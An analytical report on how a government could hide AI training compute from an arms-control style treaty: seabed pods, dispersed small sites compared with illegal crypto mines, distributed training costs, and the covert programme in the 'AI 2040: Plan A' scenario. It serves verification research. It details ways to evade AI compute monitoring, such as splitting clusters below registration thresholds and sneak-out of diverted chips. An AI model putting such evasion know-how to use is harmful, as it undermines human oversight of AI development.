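A listening device could pick out the tone if it arrived at about 75 decibels or more. That gives a detection range of 3 km for the quietest estimate and 60 km for the loudest. Sound in shallow water repeatedly hits the bottom and loses more energy than the formula allows for, so the preferred working range is 5 to 20 km.

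The United States' long-standing network of underwater microphones for tracking submarines would therefore be little help. It relies on a layer of the ocean 600 to 1,200 metres down that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, and sound from a pod on the shallow coastal seabed would hardly reach that layer. A rival would have to bring a sensor close to the pod. An American sonobuoy, a floating microphone that an aircraft can drop, covers the right frequencies and works for up to eight hours. Two of them can locate a source by taking bearings on it.

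Teague and colleagues conclude that the sensors would probably have to be inside the 22 km of territorial sea, but that depends on where the cluster is. If it were 10 km from shore, like HiCloud's site, a ship just outside the boundary could be 12 km away from it. By the simple formula, the ship would detect any source above 136 decibels, which is about the middle of the estimated range. The cluster might therefore be detectable from international waters on a quiet day, which would give the operator a reason to build closer to shore.

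Detecting the tone would not identify its source, because ships' generators, oil platforms, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies. A source that never moved, in a place with no declared installation, would be more suspicious, but confirming that it never moved would take repeated measurements. A nearby wind farm would make the cluster much harder to pick out. The study puts one offshore turbine at about 156 decibels, so 50 would produce about 400 times as much sound as the loudest estimate for the cluster, though spread over more frequencies.

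The rhythm of the computers' power use might help with attribution, a possibility the study doesn't consider. Part of a transformer's noise comes from its windings, where the force grows with the square of the current. If training made the current drop by 30% about once a second, the force would roughly halve each time. But the core's hum is usually louder and would hardly change, so a listener would probably have to be very close to notice the rhythm.

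A small unmanned submarine with sonar would settle the matter. It can map the seabed from the echoes of sound pulses, and 75 steel pods in rows would be obvious. Scanning a strip 200 metres wide at 1.5 metres a second, one submarine would cover about 26 square kilometres a day, so it would need 85 days to survey 100 km of coast out to the 22 km limit. A country that was listening could detect the submarine by its pulses. Teague and colleagues suggest that a treaty could provide for such surveys or for permanent microphones on the seabed, and a state that refused them would attract suspicion.

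### Hulls, cables and cranes

Teague and colleagues expect a rival to have its best chance of finding the cluster before it is running, while its parts are still above water. Cameras and radar satellites can watch shipyards and ships, but they can't see a pod 30 metres down. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the team assumes that 20 to 30 yards could make the pressure hulls for pods. An analyst who counted the hulls leaving those yards might notice an order for 75 that no navy or company had announced.

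Watching only submarine yards would probably miss some potential builders of underwater data centres. At 35 metres, the water presses on a hull with about 3.5 times atmospheric pressure, while a submarine has to withstand at least ten times that. Many factories that make industrial tanks could probably learn to build for the smaller load. The American company Subsea Cloud proposes to avoid the load altogether by filling its pods with a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, so that the pressure inside matches the pressure outside. Nobody has independently confirmed that any of these pods are operating. In Shanghai, a harbour construction company built the whole project.

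The power cable is a better clue. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy ones that would supply a cluster. Commercial ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. Radar satellites can detect ships at night and through cloud, so analysts can compare the two records to find a ship that has switched off its transmitter. Agencies already use this method against illegal fishing and sanctions evasion.

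A state could still lay the cable before an agreement took effect, or as part of an ordinary project such as an offshore wind farm, which needs heavy cables to shore and visits from crane ships. At an average output of 40% of capacity, a 375 MW farm would produce as much electricity as the reference cluster uses, and its export cable could bring power from land when the wind dropped. The cluster would need only short links to the nearest turbines. Less electricity would reach the shore, but the state's own utility would hold the records. HiCloud's site already combines undersea computing with offshore wind, but it buys its wind power through the state grid at commercial rates, according to Caixin Global, so its use would appear on a bill.

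Underwater data centres are also becoming normal in China. TMTPost's *广东：支持珠江口西岸都市圈地区探索海底数据中心建设* reports that Guangdong province's new computing plan, issued in November, supports exploring them on the western side of the Pearl River estuary. Each commercial project would make a hidden one less conspicuous and give crews and factories experience that a state could use later.

Installing the pods would be conspicuous however the state explained it. The Shanghai cabin travelled 220 km by sea to the wind farm, where a crane ship lowered it at 0.1 metres a minute onto piles in the seabed, with 18 centimetres of clearance. If one ship could place a cabin every week, 65 cabins would take 15 months. A state could use more ships or lighter pods, but a rival would still have many clear days to photograph them. Installing the pods would also be slower than installing trailer turbines like those at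 Southaven, and would add more to the breakout time than the power supply would.

### Repairs every few days

Teague and colleagues consider repair the greatest obstacle to training a large model underwater. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions grow in proportion to the number of chips, the reference cluster would have one every half hour.

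Many interruptions need only a restart, but others need a technician to clean an optical connector, reseat a plug or replace a part. Inside a sealed pod, a failed server stays off until a ship raises the whole pod. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight to a server, would have about 17,000 interruptions a year. If one in ten left a server unusable, the cluster would lose about 1,700 of its 12,500 servers a year, or 14%. Natick's low failure rate suggests that sealed nitrogen would help, but Natick ran ordinary servers without AI chips, and clean air does little for the optical links that cause many of the interruptions. A network for 8,192 chips can need nearly 300 switches, so one for 100,000 would need thousands, with far more links than switches.

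A state could install spare servers and links and let software route around failures. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could accept the added cost and delay if it valued secrecy more than speed. Otherwise, it would have to raise the pods for repair. If the operator raised each of 75 pods once a year, a crane ship would have to visit every five days, and the visits would quickly show up in shipping records. Subsea Cloud says it can recover a pod in 4 to 16 hours, but it has not demonstrated this at scale.

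HiCloud made maintenance cheaper by keeping its power equipment above the waves, which a secret builder could not do. The chips in sealed pods would also become outdated. The pods are designed to stay down for three to five years, while a new generation of AI chips appears every 12 to 18 months. If efficiency improved at the pace seen at Google's Omaha campus, the newest chips after three years would do four times as much computing per watt as those in the pod. Partly for these reasons, the study rates the seabed as a much less likely hiding place than an underground hall or a building disguised as a factory, where technicians could walk in.

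A rival that found the cluster could disable it more easily than a cluster inside a mountain. The explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic in 2022 showed how hard it is to prove who damaged something on the seabed. Researchers have used ordinary loudspeakers to disrupt hard drives under water, though flash storage has no moving parts for the sound to disturb. Cutting the power cable would be simpler. The owner would then have to bring one of the world's few suitable repair ships to the break, where satellites could see it.

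## Many small sites: illegal crypto mines and dispersed clusters

A cluster inside a mountain or on the seabed still releases 150 MW of heat in one place. A state could instead divide the cluster among many small sites, each drawing no more power than a shopping centre, a hotel or a supermarket. Illegal cryptocurrency mines are the best test so far of how hard such sites are to find. These are rooms full of computers that do repetitive arithmetic day and night to earn coins such as bitcoin.

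### How Malaysia and Iran hunt for mines

Crypto mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator pays for the electricity and the taxes. Many operators instead rent a shop or a house and connect their machines ahead of the meter to avoid paying for power. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, told parliament that it had detected 13,827 suspected sites, and DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) puts the utility's losses from 2020 to August 2025 at more than $1 billion. Between 2022 and May 2026 police made 3,049 raids and seized 75,578 machines, about 25 a raid, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). At 3.3 kW each, the average for Iran's mines, 25 machines would draw about 80 kW, roughly as much as 70 American homes.

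Stealing electricity helps the utility find illegal mines. In Protos' *Malaysian minister says crypto miners behind $722M electricity theft*, a deputy energy minister says that miners feel safe because their premises have no meter, but that utilities can detect unusual consumption across an area. One way is to compare the power leaving a street's transformer with the total on the customers' meters. If the transformer delivers 500 kW and the meters add up to 400 kW, losses in the wires might account for 20 kW of the difference, and theft accounts for the other 80 kW.

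This comparison works best where every customer has a smart meter that reports its readings often. The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026) reports 5,133 such cases from 2021 to 2025. Even if all of these cases were mines, they would make up only 37% of the suspected sites, so other methods must have found most of the sites.

The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes some of those methods. Drones with thermal cameras fly over rows of shops and abandoned houses, while police on the ground carry sensors that detect irregular power use. Residents also complain about strange birdsong, which miners play from recordings to cover the noise of their fans. The miners move often and put up heat shields, which can hide a hot wall but not the warm air that has to leave the building.

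Iran requires a licence for crypto mining, and its subsidised electricity makes unlicensed mining very profitable. Fortune (2021) reported that the government had enlisted spies to find machines in homes and mosques. By June 2026 the government was offering rewards for tips, *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reports. ForkLog's *Nearly 400,000 Illegal ASIC Miners Discovered in Iran* reports that most illegal miners pose as industrial firms to get a cheaper tariff. An AI cluster could similarly hide in a smelter's load. WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining* lists 104 farms uncovered in Tehran Province, with 1,465 machines and a total load of 3,359 kW, an average of 32 kW per farm.

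### How many the searchers missed

The head of Tehran's electricity distribution company estimated that 427,000 machines were running across Iran and using more than 1,400 MW. More than 95% of them had no licence. Iranian police seized 7,556 machines in four months of 2026 (Odoğlu 2026, *İran polisi*). At that pace they would seize about 6% of the unlicensed machines in a year, if the estimate still held and nobody replaced the seized machines.

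A nationwide internet outage led to a higher estimate. Mining machines cannot earn anything offline, and *Crypto Mining Blamed for Up to 20% of Iran's Power Imbalance* (Ayan) reports that an official of the state power company said more than 900,000 illegal machines had shut down. At 3.3 kW each, that many machines would use about 3,000 MW, or around 4% of Iran's record demand. A drop that large would be visible on the grid even if nobody knew where any of the mines were. Officials do have a motive to exaggerate, since miners are a convenient explanation for blackouts.

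Ayan puts the number of machines seized at more than 250,000. The authorities found about 22% of the illegal machines if the higher estimate is right, and about 38% if the lower one is. Malaysia's figures include only the sites that officials found. A telecoms expert at the University of Malaya told DW that the utility's billion-dollar loss is therefore probably a lower bound.

In both countries, the state was the one searching. It had the utility's records, could fly drones over any street and could send police into buildings. A rival looking for AI sites in a foreign country would have none of these powers. It also couldn't rely on signs of electricity theft, because a government's own sites would pay their bills or have the utility's cooperation. The miners kept most of their machines running even without a state's money or protection. The states' record of finding mines is therefore closer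 to an upper limit on what a foreign rival could find than to a forecast of it.

### What shows at 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW

Cooling equipment is the main external sign of a small data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe how it changes with the data centre's size. The table applies their three sizes to the reference cluster, using 1.5 kW per H100e instead of their round figure of 1 kW.

| Split of the reference cluster | H100e per site | Typical cooling outside | Data centres of this size or larger, worldwide |
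|---|---|---|---|
| 15 sites of 10 MW | 6,700 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 150 sites of 1 MW | 670 | Air-cooled chillers | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 1,500 sites of 100 kW | 67 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A 10 MW hall needs about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks odd. A 1 MW site needs only the kind of chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container. Its outdoor units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings, and the rest of its exterior is not distinctive either.

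The 10 MW case is less clear-cut than this suggests, because six air-cooled chillers like those at Colossus 2 could replace the towers. An operator could also put the hall inside an 80,000-square-metre shopping centre, which might itself need 10 MW of cooling on a hot day. The only unusual sign would then be heavy cooling in cold weather, as at the Beijing complex.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested the visual method in 2025 with a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW threshold on this result but warn against reading too much into it. One open study cannot show that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may do better.

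Four misses are weak evidence. A program that could recognise half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Success above 10 MW also doesn't mean the program could search a country. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of ten million buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false leads to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellite pictures as a first filter and recommend combining them with independent evidence, such as electricity records.

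### The chance of finding at least one

Splitting a cluster makes each site harder to find but gives a searcher more targets. If a searcher finds each of n sites with probability p, and the searches succeed or fail independently, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a state has 15 sites and each has a 10% risk of being found, the chance that at least one is found is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. With 150 sites at 2% each, the chance rises to 95%, because the risk per site is five times lower but there are ten times as many sites. Splitting further makes complete secrecy easier only if the risk per site falls faster than the number of sites grows.

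The 10% and 2% are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often one state finds another's hidden data centres. The Iranian police's rate of about 6% a year gives some idea of what a search with full powers can achieve against very small sites. If a foreign rival were sixty times less successful, with a 0.1% chance of finding each site in a year, it would still have a 78% chance of finding at least one of 1,500 sites that year.

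The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that each site's chance of being found is independent of the others. The sites would probably share a design, and a method that failed on one would tend to fail on all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival's method cannot detect this design at all, and that otherwise each site is twice as likely to be found. The average risk per site is unchanged, but the chance of finding at least one of the 15 sites falls from 79% to 48%. With 150 sites it is 50%, and adding more sites cannot raise it further.

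A rival also has to recognise what it has found. A container with chips equivalent to 67 H100s might belong to a university or a small cloud company. If the rival recognised only one in five of the sites it found, its chance of finding and recognising at least one of 15 sites would be 26%.

| Split | Risk per site | Independent | Method has an even chance of being useless | One find in five recognised |
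|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 sites | 10% | 79% | 48% | 26% |
| 150 sites | 2% | 95% | 50% | 45% |
| 1,500 sites | 0.1% | 78% | 48% | 26% |

In Malaysia, finding one illegal mine has sometimes led to others. Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that on 22 and 23 July 2026, police in the state of Johor raided four rented premises with 71 machines, which had been running for about a month. They arrested a manager and two technicians who looked after all four sites, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). Shared staff, landlords, suppliers and network connections can link one site to another. Tenaga Nasional uses such links, and The Star's *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms* (2025) describes the company's database of the owners and tenants of suspect premises.

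A government could give each site its own crew and cover story, which would weaken the links between sites. Finding one site might then be enough for a rival to accuse the government of cheating, but not enough to stop the programme. If there were 15 independent sites, each with a 10% chance of being found, the rival would find 1.5 on average, or a tenth of the computing. Its chance of finding eight or more, over half, would be about one in 30,000. A rival that relies on the threat of attack would need to find most of the sites, so dispersal can defeat that threat even when it fails to keep the programme secret.

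### What it costs to train across many sites

Chips in a normal cluster exchange results after every training step, over links of 400 gigabits a second or more, so training a large model on separate sites wastes some of the computing. Google researchers and others have developed a family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it for a number of steps on its own share of the data. The sites then average the changes and continue from the result. They can compress the changes before sending them.

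A model with 250 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter. Sending all of it over an ordinary 100-megabit connection would take 22 hours, but compressing it 150-fold would cut that to 9 minutes.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator of such training from published experiments. It multiplies several sources of loss:

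efficiency = interval × compression × divergence × splitting

The first factor is a loss of 2 to 10% because copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. The second, compression, loses about 1%. The third is usually the largest loss, because the average of many copies trained on different data is worse than one copy trained on all of it. It can leave anywhere from 15% to 90% of the computing useful. The last factor applies only when a model is too big for one site and has to span several.

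Rahman then looked for the cheapest way to train models of various sizes within about two years, using sites with no more than 16 H100e each, connected at 100 megabits a second.

| Size of training run | Sites | Efficiency | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 80% | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 37% | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | 26% | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 15% | $441 million |

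At 10²⁵ FLOP, training across dispersed sites costs about three times as much as training in one place. The same run costs $13 million with links of 1 gigabit per second and $2.8 billion with links of 10 megabits per second. Latency, the delay before a message arrives, hardly matters because sending the data takes much longer.

These costs also don't fully reflect the loss of model quality. Each site has to hold a whole copy of the model, so the model must be small, and training a small model for very long has diminishing returns. Rahman estimates that the 625 sites would produce a model only as good as one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single cluster, less than a third of the sites' nominal compute.

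The number of sites matters a lot for the reference cluster. Rahman's simulator gives 82% efficiency for 16 small sites linked at a gigabit a second. A 10 MW site finishes its training steps about 400 times as fast as one with 16 H100s, so it would need a link of roughly 400 gigabits a second for the same efficiency. Operators of large data centres routinely buy links of that speed. With them, fifteen 10 MW sites might train about as fast as 80,000 H100e in one place. Rahman also cites an earlier study that judged it feasible to train across 23 large data centres with 4,800 km of fibre and a total draw of 10 GW.

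If 1,500 sites did no better than the 15% in the table, they would train only as fast as 15,000 H100e in one place while still releasing 150 MW of heat. To match 100,000 H100e in one place, the state would need about 670,000 H100e and 1,000 MW. Better links between sites would reduce the extra hardware and power needed, but a state that chose very small sites to avoid attention could still end up with far more electricity use and heat to explain.

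Rahman's figures are uncertain at this scale. The experiments behind the main factors used models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, and the simulator extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest real test of this kind, Covenant-72B, trained a 72.7-billion-parameter model over the internet. It spent 94.5% of its time computing, and its compression was much better than Rahman had first assumed, so the simulator may overestimate some of the losses. But that run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

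Network traffic might also reveal the sites. Rahman points out that each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average speed of an American home connection. But 40 megabits a second around the clock comes to about 13 terabytes a month, many times what a household uses. An internet provider could notice this, though a small business that stores video might send as much. Rahman expects that the operator could disguise the traffic and rates this kind of monitoring as very ineffective. That judgement seems right when the operator is a state that controls its own internet providers.

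### Work that splits easily

Running a finished model needs much less communication than training one. One server, or a few, can answer a request without help from other sites, so only the question and the answer have to be sent. A site with 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. A 100 kW site with 67 H100e could hold several copies. A state that already had a capable model could run it on 1,500 scattered sites with little loss, for example as a large number of automated researchers.

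Rahman expects fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower task) and reinforcement learning to be easier to spread across sites than initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and then learns from the results. The attempts are ordinary inference, so each site can run them separately.

Some proposed controls depend on this difference. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of about 128 chips communicate freely among themselves while limiting what passes in and out, so that the chips can answer requests but not join a large training run. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a prototype that withstood basic attempts to evade it, including DiLoCo. This result is compatible with Rahman's finding that distributed training works, because the limit applies only to chips that inspectors know about and can fit with equipment,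 which excludes those at hidden sites.

### A threshold of 16 H100s

In 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted one of the strictest proposed treaties, with a very low threshold meant to prevent evasion by dispersal. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's, and require states to register every cluster with more than 16 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals, with thresholds equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 H100s. All 1,500 sites of 67 H100e would escape regulation under the first, and all 150 sites of 670 H100e would escape it under the second.

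To stay under MIRI's threshold, the reference cluster would have to be split into 6,250 sites of 24 kW each. Rahman writes that sites below a regulator's threshold would be undetectable by thermal and electrical means. But the crypto-mining farms that officials found in Tehran Province drew only 32 kW on average, which suggests that this claim is too strong. Those officials were working with the local utility, though, and many of the miners were stealing its electricity or claiming the wrong tariff. Rahman's claim is probably close to the truth for a rival with no access to the country's grid.

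MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which summarises Rahman's work, describes a gap in the treaty's definition of a cluster. The treaty already counted separate chips as one cluster if they worked together over a network, but an operator whose small site was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger. The definition was also based on computing speed and ignored memory. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are just under 16 H100e in speed but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times that of 16 H100s, so each site could train a much larger model.

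MIRI proposes also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. This would cut the largest model that one unregistered site could train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion, and an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. According to the April post, the evader's cost would nearly double. Rahman's paper, published a month later, puts the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

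The post concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and one would talk. Rahman's results weaken this argument for smaller runs. A run on the scale of GPT-4 needs 101 sites before the memory limit, and about 75 people could look after them if each crew of three covered four premises, as in Johor. Exceeding the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only two sites, so the number of sites would not expose a violation of that size. Rahman also rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private evaders but not very effective against states.

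The chance that short-notice inspections would find a hidden site depends on how many similar buildings there are. Under their last arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. If 1,500 hidden sites were among 30,000 data centres and inspectors chose 18 at random, they would have a 60% chance of visiting at least one hidden site. If the sites were among a million ordinary business premises, the chance would be under 3%. Inspectors would therefore need a reason to pick a particular building, and electricity use will become a weaker reason as chips become more efficient. With the best chips of 2028, 16 H100e would draw about 8 kW, about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

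## The secret programme in "AI 2040: Plan A"

A government may hide a compute cluster a year before a treaty sends out inspectors. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, works through such a case. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race to build superintelligence ends in disaster. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do instead. The United States and China agree to slow down and inspect each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Because the plan assumes that neither government trusts the other, the group also wrote a branch of the story in which China cheats.

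### What the agreement would count

Under Plan A the two governments would control new chips at the source, since only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. They would then find the existing chips and move them into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports the group's estimate that the governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are easy to find because they sit in huge sites that use as much electricity as power plants produce. The customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC would lead to the rest.

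Electricity therefore helps mainly with the sites that almost nobody is hiding. Finding diverted chips depends on sales records.

Phones and personal computers would add little to a secret programme, and no government could secretly enlist enough of them to train a frontier model. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, put the useful computing capacity outside large data centres at about 1% of the world's total. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10% of all those in the world.

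Plan A also keeps new data centres open to attack. Kokotajlo suggests chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. He also suggests that the United States build its new sites in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war. In the branch where China cheats, it prepares a way out of this vulnerability.

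### How many chips a state could hide

In one branch of "AI 2040: Plan A", the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret AI project beneath a hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo says his team worked out how much power the site would need, how smuggled chips would get there and how fast research would go with that many chips.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating, assuming that China starts diverting them a year before the agreement and the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 in the scenario, so this range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median is about 1.5 million, before any allowance for the chance that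 somebody discovers the project. The story itself uses 500,000.

Real smuggling offers a rough check on these figures. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, was about 3% of the world's stock, more than twice the top of Plan A's range. Many of these chips presumably run in ordinary Chinese data centres, where inspectors would find them. But indictments and press reports point to only about 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate left no such evidence.

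The world's stock would also grow about ninefold between the end of 2025 and the start of 2029, so the same 660,000 H100e would be only 0.3% of the total. A state that began diverting chips several years before a deal would therefore gain few that were still significant by the time of the deal. But it would have more time to prepare the site, and tunnels and power lines don't become outdated as chips do.

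Alexander writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's own chips were in audited sites, which is hard to reconcile with the supplement. A hidden 1.5 million H100e would be 1.5% of China's chips only if China owned 100 million H100e, half of the world's stock. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had closer to a tenth at the end of 2025. If that share held, the median hidden project would contain about 7% of China's computing capacity, so inspectors checking Chinese records would have a larger gap to notice.

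### From chips to megawatts

Two ratios from Google's Omaha campus convert these numbers into power: 1.19 kW of IT power per H100e today and 0.44 kW projected for 2028. The last column below uses the 2028 ratio, multiplied by 1.2 to include cooling and losses.

| Hidden computing capacity | Share of 200 million H100e | IT power, today's ratio | IT power, 2028 ratio | Whole site, 2028 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
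| 200,000 H100e (low end) | 0.1% | 240 MW | 90 MW | 105 MW |
| 500,000 H100e (the story) | 0.25% | 600 MW | 220 MW | 260 MW |
| 1.5 million H100e (median) | 0.75% | 1,800 MW | 660 MW | 790 MW |
| 2.8 million H100e (high end) | 1.4% | 3,300 MW | 1,200 MW | 1,500 MW |

At the 2028 ratio, the story's project has five times the computing capacity of the reference cluster but draws only 1.8 times as much power. Even that may be too high, because the figure of 0.44 kW per H100e is an average over a campus that includes halls from 2024. The fifth Omaha building alone would need about 0.2 kW per H100e. If the smugglers obtained only the kind of chips in that building, 500,000 H100e would need about 120 MW for the whole site, less than the reference cluster.

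Huawei's chips at Horinger need about 2.1 kW per H100e, so the same project would draw more than 1,000 MW for the computers alone. If the Chinese government cheated, it would do better to hide its most efficient foreign chips and leave the domestic ones in declared data centres. An analyst who knew the number of missing chips but not their type could expect a site that draws between 120 MW and over 1,000 MW.

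A hydroelectric station is a sensible choice at these sizes if it is large. Hydropower stations often average less than half of their capacity over a year, because rivers run low for months. A 1,000 MW station could spare 260 MW only by noticeably reducing its supply to the grid, and it could not support the 714 MW that the project would need at today's ratio. China's Three Gorges station has averaged roughly 9,000 to 13,000 MW over a year, depending on the river. A 260 MW cluster would take 2 or 3% of that, far less than the difference between a wet year and a dry one. The water passing through the station would also carry away the cluster's heat.

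### Starting from bare ground

Openly built sites show how long such a project might take from scratch. Epoch AI has found that gigawatt data centres take between 1 and 3.6 years to build. At Abilene, 27 months passed between the first land clearing and Oracle's statement that it had delivered 618 MW, almost exactly what the story's 500,000 H100e would need at today's power per H100e. At the 2028 figure they would need 220 MW, which is close to the capacity of the first stage of Colossus 2, built by xAI in eight months.

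Heavy equipment can take longer to obtain than the buildings take to construct. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study of what a national AI project would need, reports lead times of years for essential infrastructure. A government can shorten the wait. IFP, an American think tank, points out that the Defense Production Act lets Washington put its own contracts for gas turbines and transformers ahead of other customers' orders. China, which owns many of its equipment makers, could presumably do the same. But priority only moves an order up the queue, so other customers wait longer, and utilities whose transformers came late would have a reason to ask why.

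| Step | Fastest documented time | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain large transformers | More than a year | Orders, delays for other customers |
| Clear land and start the first 239 MW | 8 months (Colossus 2) | Bare earth, then walls and coolers |
| Fit out an existing building for 100,000 H100s | 4 months (Colossus 1) | Coolers, generators, traffic |
| Bring in more than 800 MW of turbines | 46 days (Southaven) | Rows of trailers, hot exhaust stacks |
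| Install the first racks and begin training | 19 days (Colossus 1, according to NVIDIA) | Lorries, staff |

Many of these steps can overlap, so the total time is closer to the length of the longest step than to the sum of them all. For a new site of the story's size, the breakout time would be at least eight months with the best chips and without large transformers, and more likely two years.

In principle, a watcher would have most of that time as warning. Free satellite pictures would show the cleared land, but thousands of other building sites look the same. A rival would have no heat or steady electricity use to measure until the computers started, and by then the breakout would be over. Before that, the best evidence is probably a mismatch between parts of the project, such as transformers for several hundred megawatts going to a place with no announced factory.

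### When power and cooling are already in place

In the story, the Communist Party chooses a power station, which would remove most of the slow construction steps. At an underground station with a spare hall, the builders would only have to install pipes, cables and racks.

Delivering the racks leaves little trace. At Abilene's ratio of H100e to chips, 500,000 H100e is about 197,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which fill some 2,700 racks. At ten racks to a lorry, that is about 270 loads, compared with the 30,000 lorry trips needed to remove the rock for the much smaller reference cluster. The median project of 1.5 million H100e would take about 820 loads. If crews installed 40 racks a day, they would finish the 500,000 H100e project in ten weeks, and some of the chips could start running earlier. The breakout time therefore falls from a year or two to perhaps three months.

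How much warning a rival gets then depends on where the chips come from. If China took them from audited data centres after the agreement began, the monitoring equipment would stop reporting on the first day, and the United States would have the whole ten weeks to respond. Chips that need a regular code from the rival would also stop working, so only chips made before the agreement would be worth moving. If China had diverted the chips before the agreement, as in the story, they would never have been in an audited site and would trigger no alarm, a case known in nuclear verification as "sneak-out". The rival would have to find the site by its power, heat or people, after the builders had finished the work most visible to satellites.

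The most serious objection to Plan A's estimates is that a state could prepare a shell of this kind years before anyone proposed a deal. The supplement allows for one year of diversion, and it is unclear how its results would change if a government had spent five years fitting out caverns for some other declared purpose.

Old records can partly make up for a late start. Satellite companies and space agencies keep their old pictures, so analysts who become suspicious in 2029 could look for spoil heaps and new roads in pictures from 2024. These pictures are of little use, though, if the digging had a genuine purpose at the time, such as making a cavern for a hydropower extension. Sales and shipping records also go back to before a deal. Members of the AI Futures Project argue for starting the agreement early, partly because covert projects worry them much more if the deal begins when AI is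 already speeding up its own development.

### How slowly a small project would go

Plan A's main defence is that a hidden project would be too small to matter for years, so the plan doesn't rely on finding every hidden site. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and a decisive advantage for their owner.

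A simple formula, much cruder than the group's own model, helps to explain why the answer is so uncertain:

hidden time = open time × (open compute ÷ hidden compute)ᵃ

Open time is how long today's leading projects would take if they kept racing. The exponent a describes how much research depends on computing capacity. If a is 1, halving the number of chips doubles the time. If a is close to 0, research depends on ideas and people, and chips hardly matter.

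In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e does AI research and development at the start of 2029, so open projects have 100 million. That is 200 times as much as the story's secret project and 67 times as much as the median one. Suppose the open projects would have needed one year:

| Exponent | 500,000 H100e hidden | 1.5 million H100e hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 67 years |
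| 0.5 | 14 years | 8 years |
| 0.3 | 5 years | 3.5 years |

The wait exceeds ten years only if the exponent is at least 0.43 for the smaller project and 0.55 for the larger one. Both values are plausible, but nobody has measured the exponent for research that AI systems do mostly by themselves, and a moderately lower value would shorten the wait to a few years.

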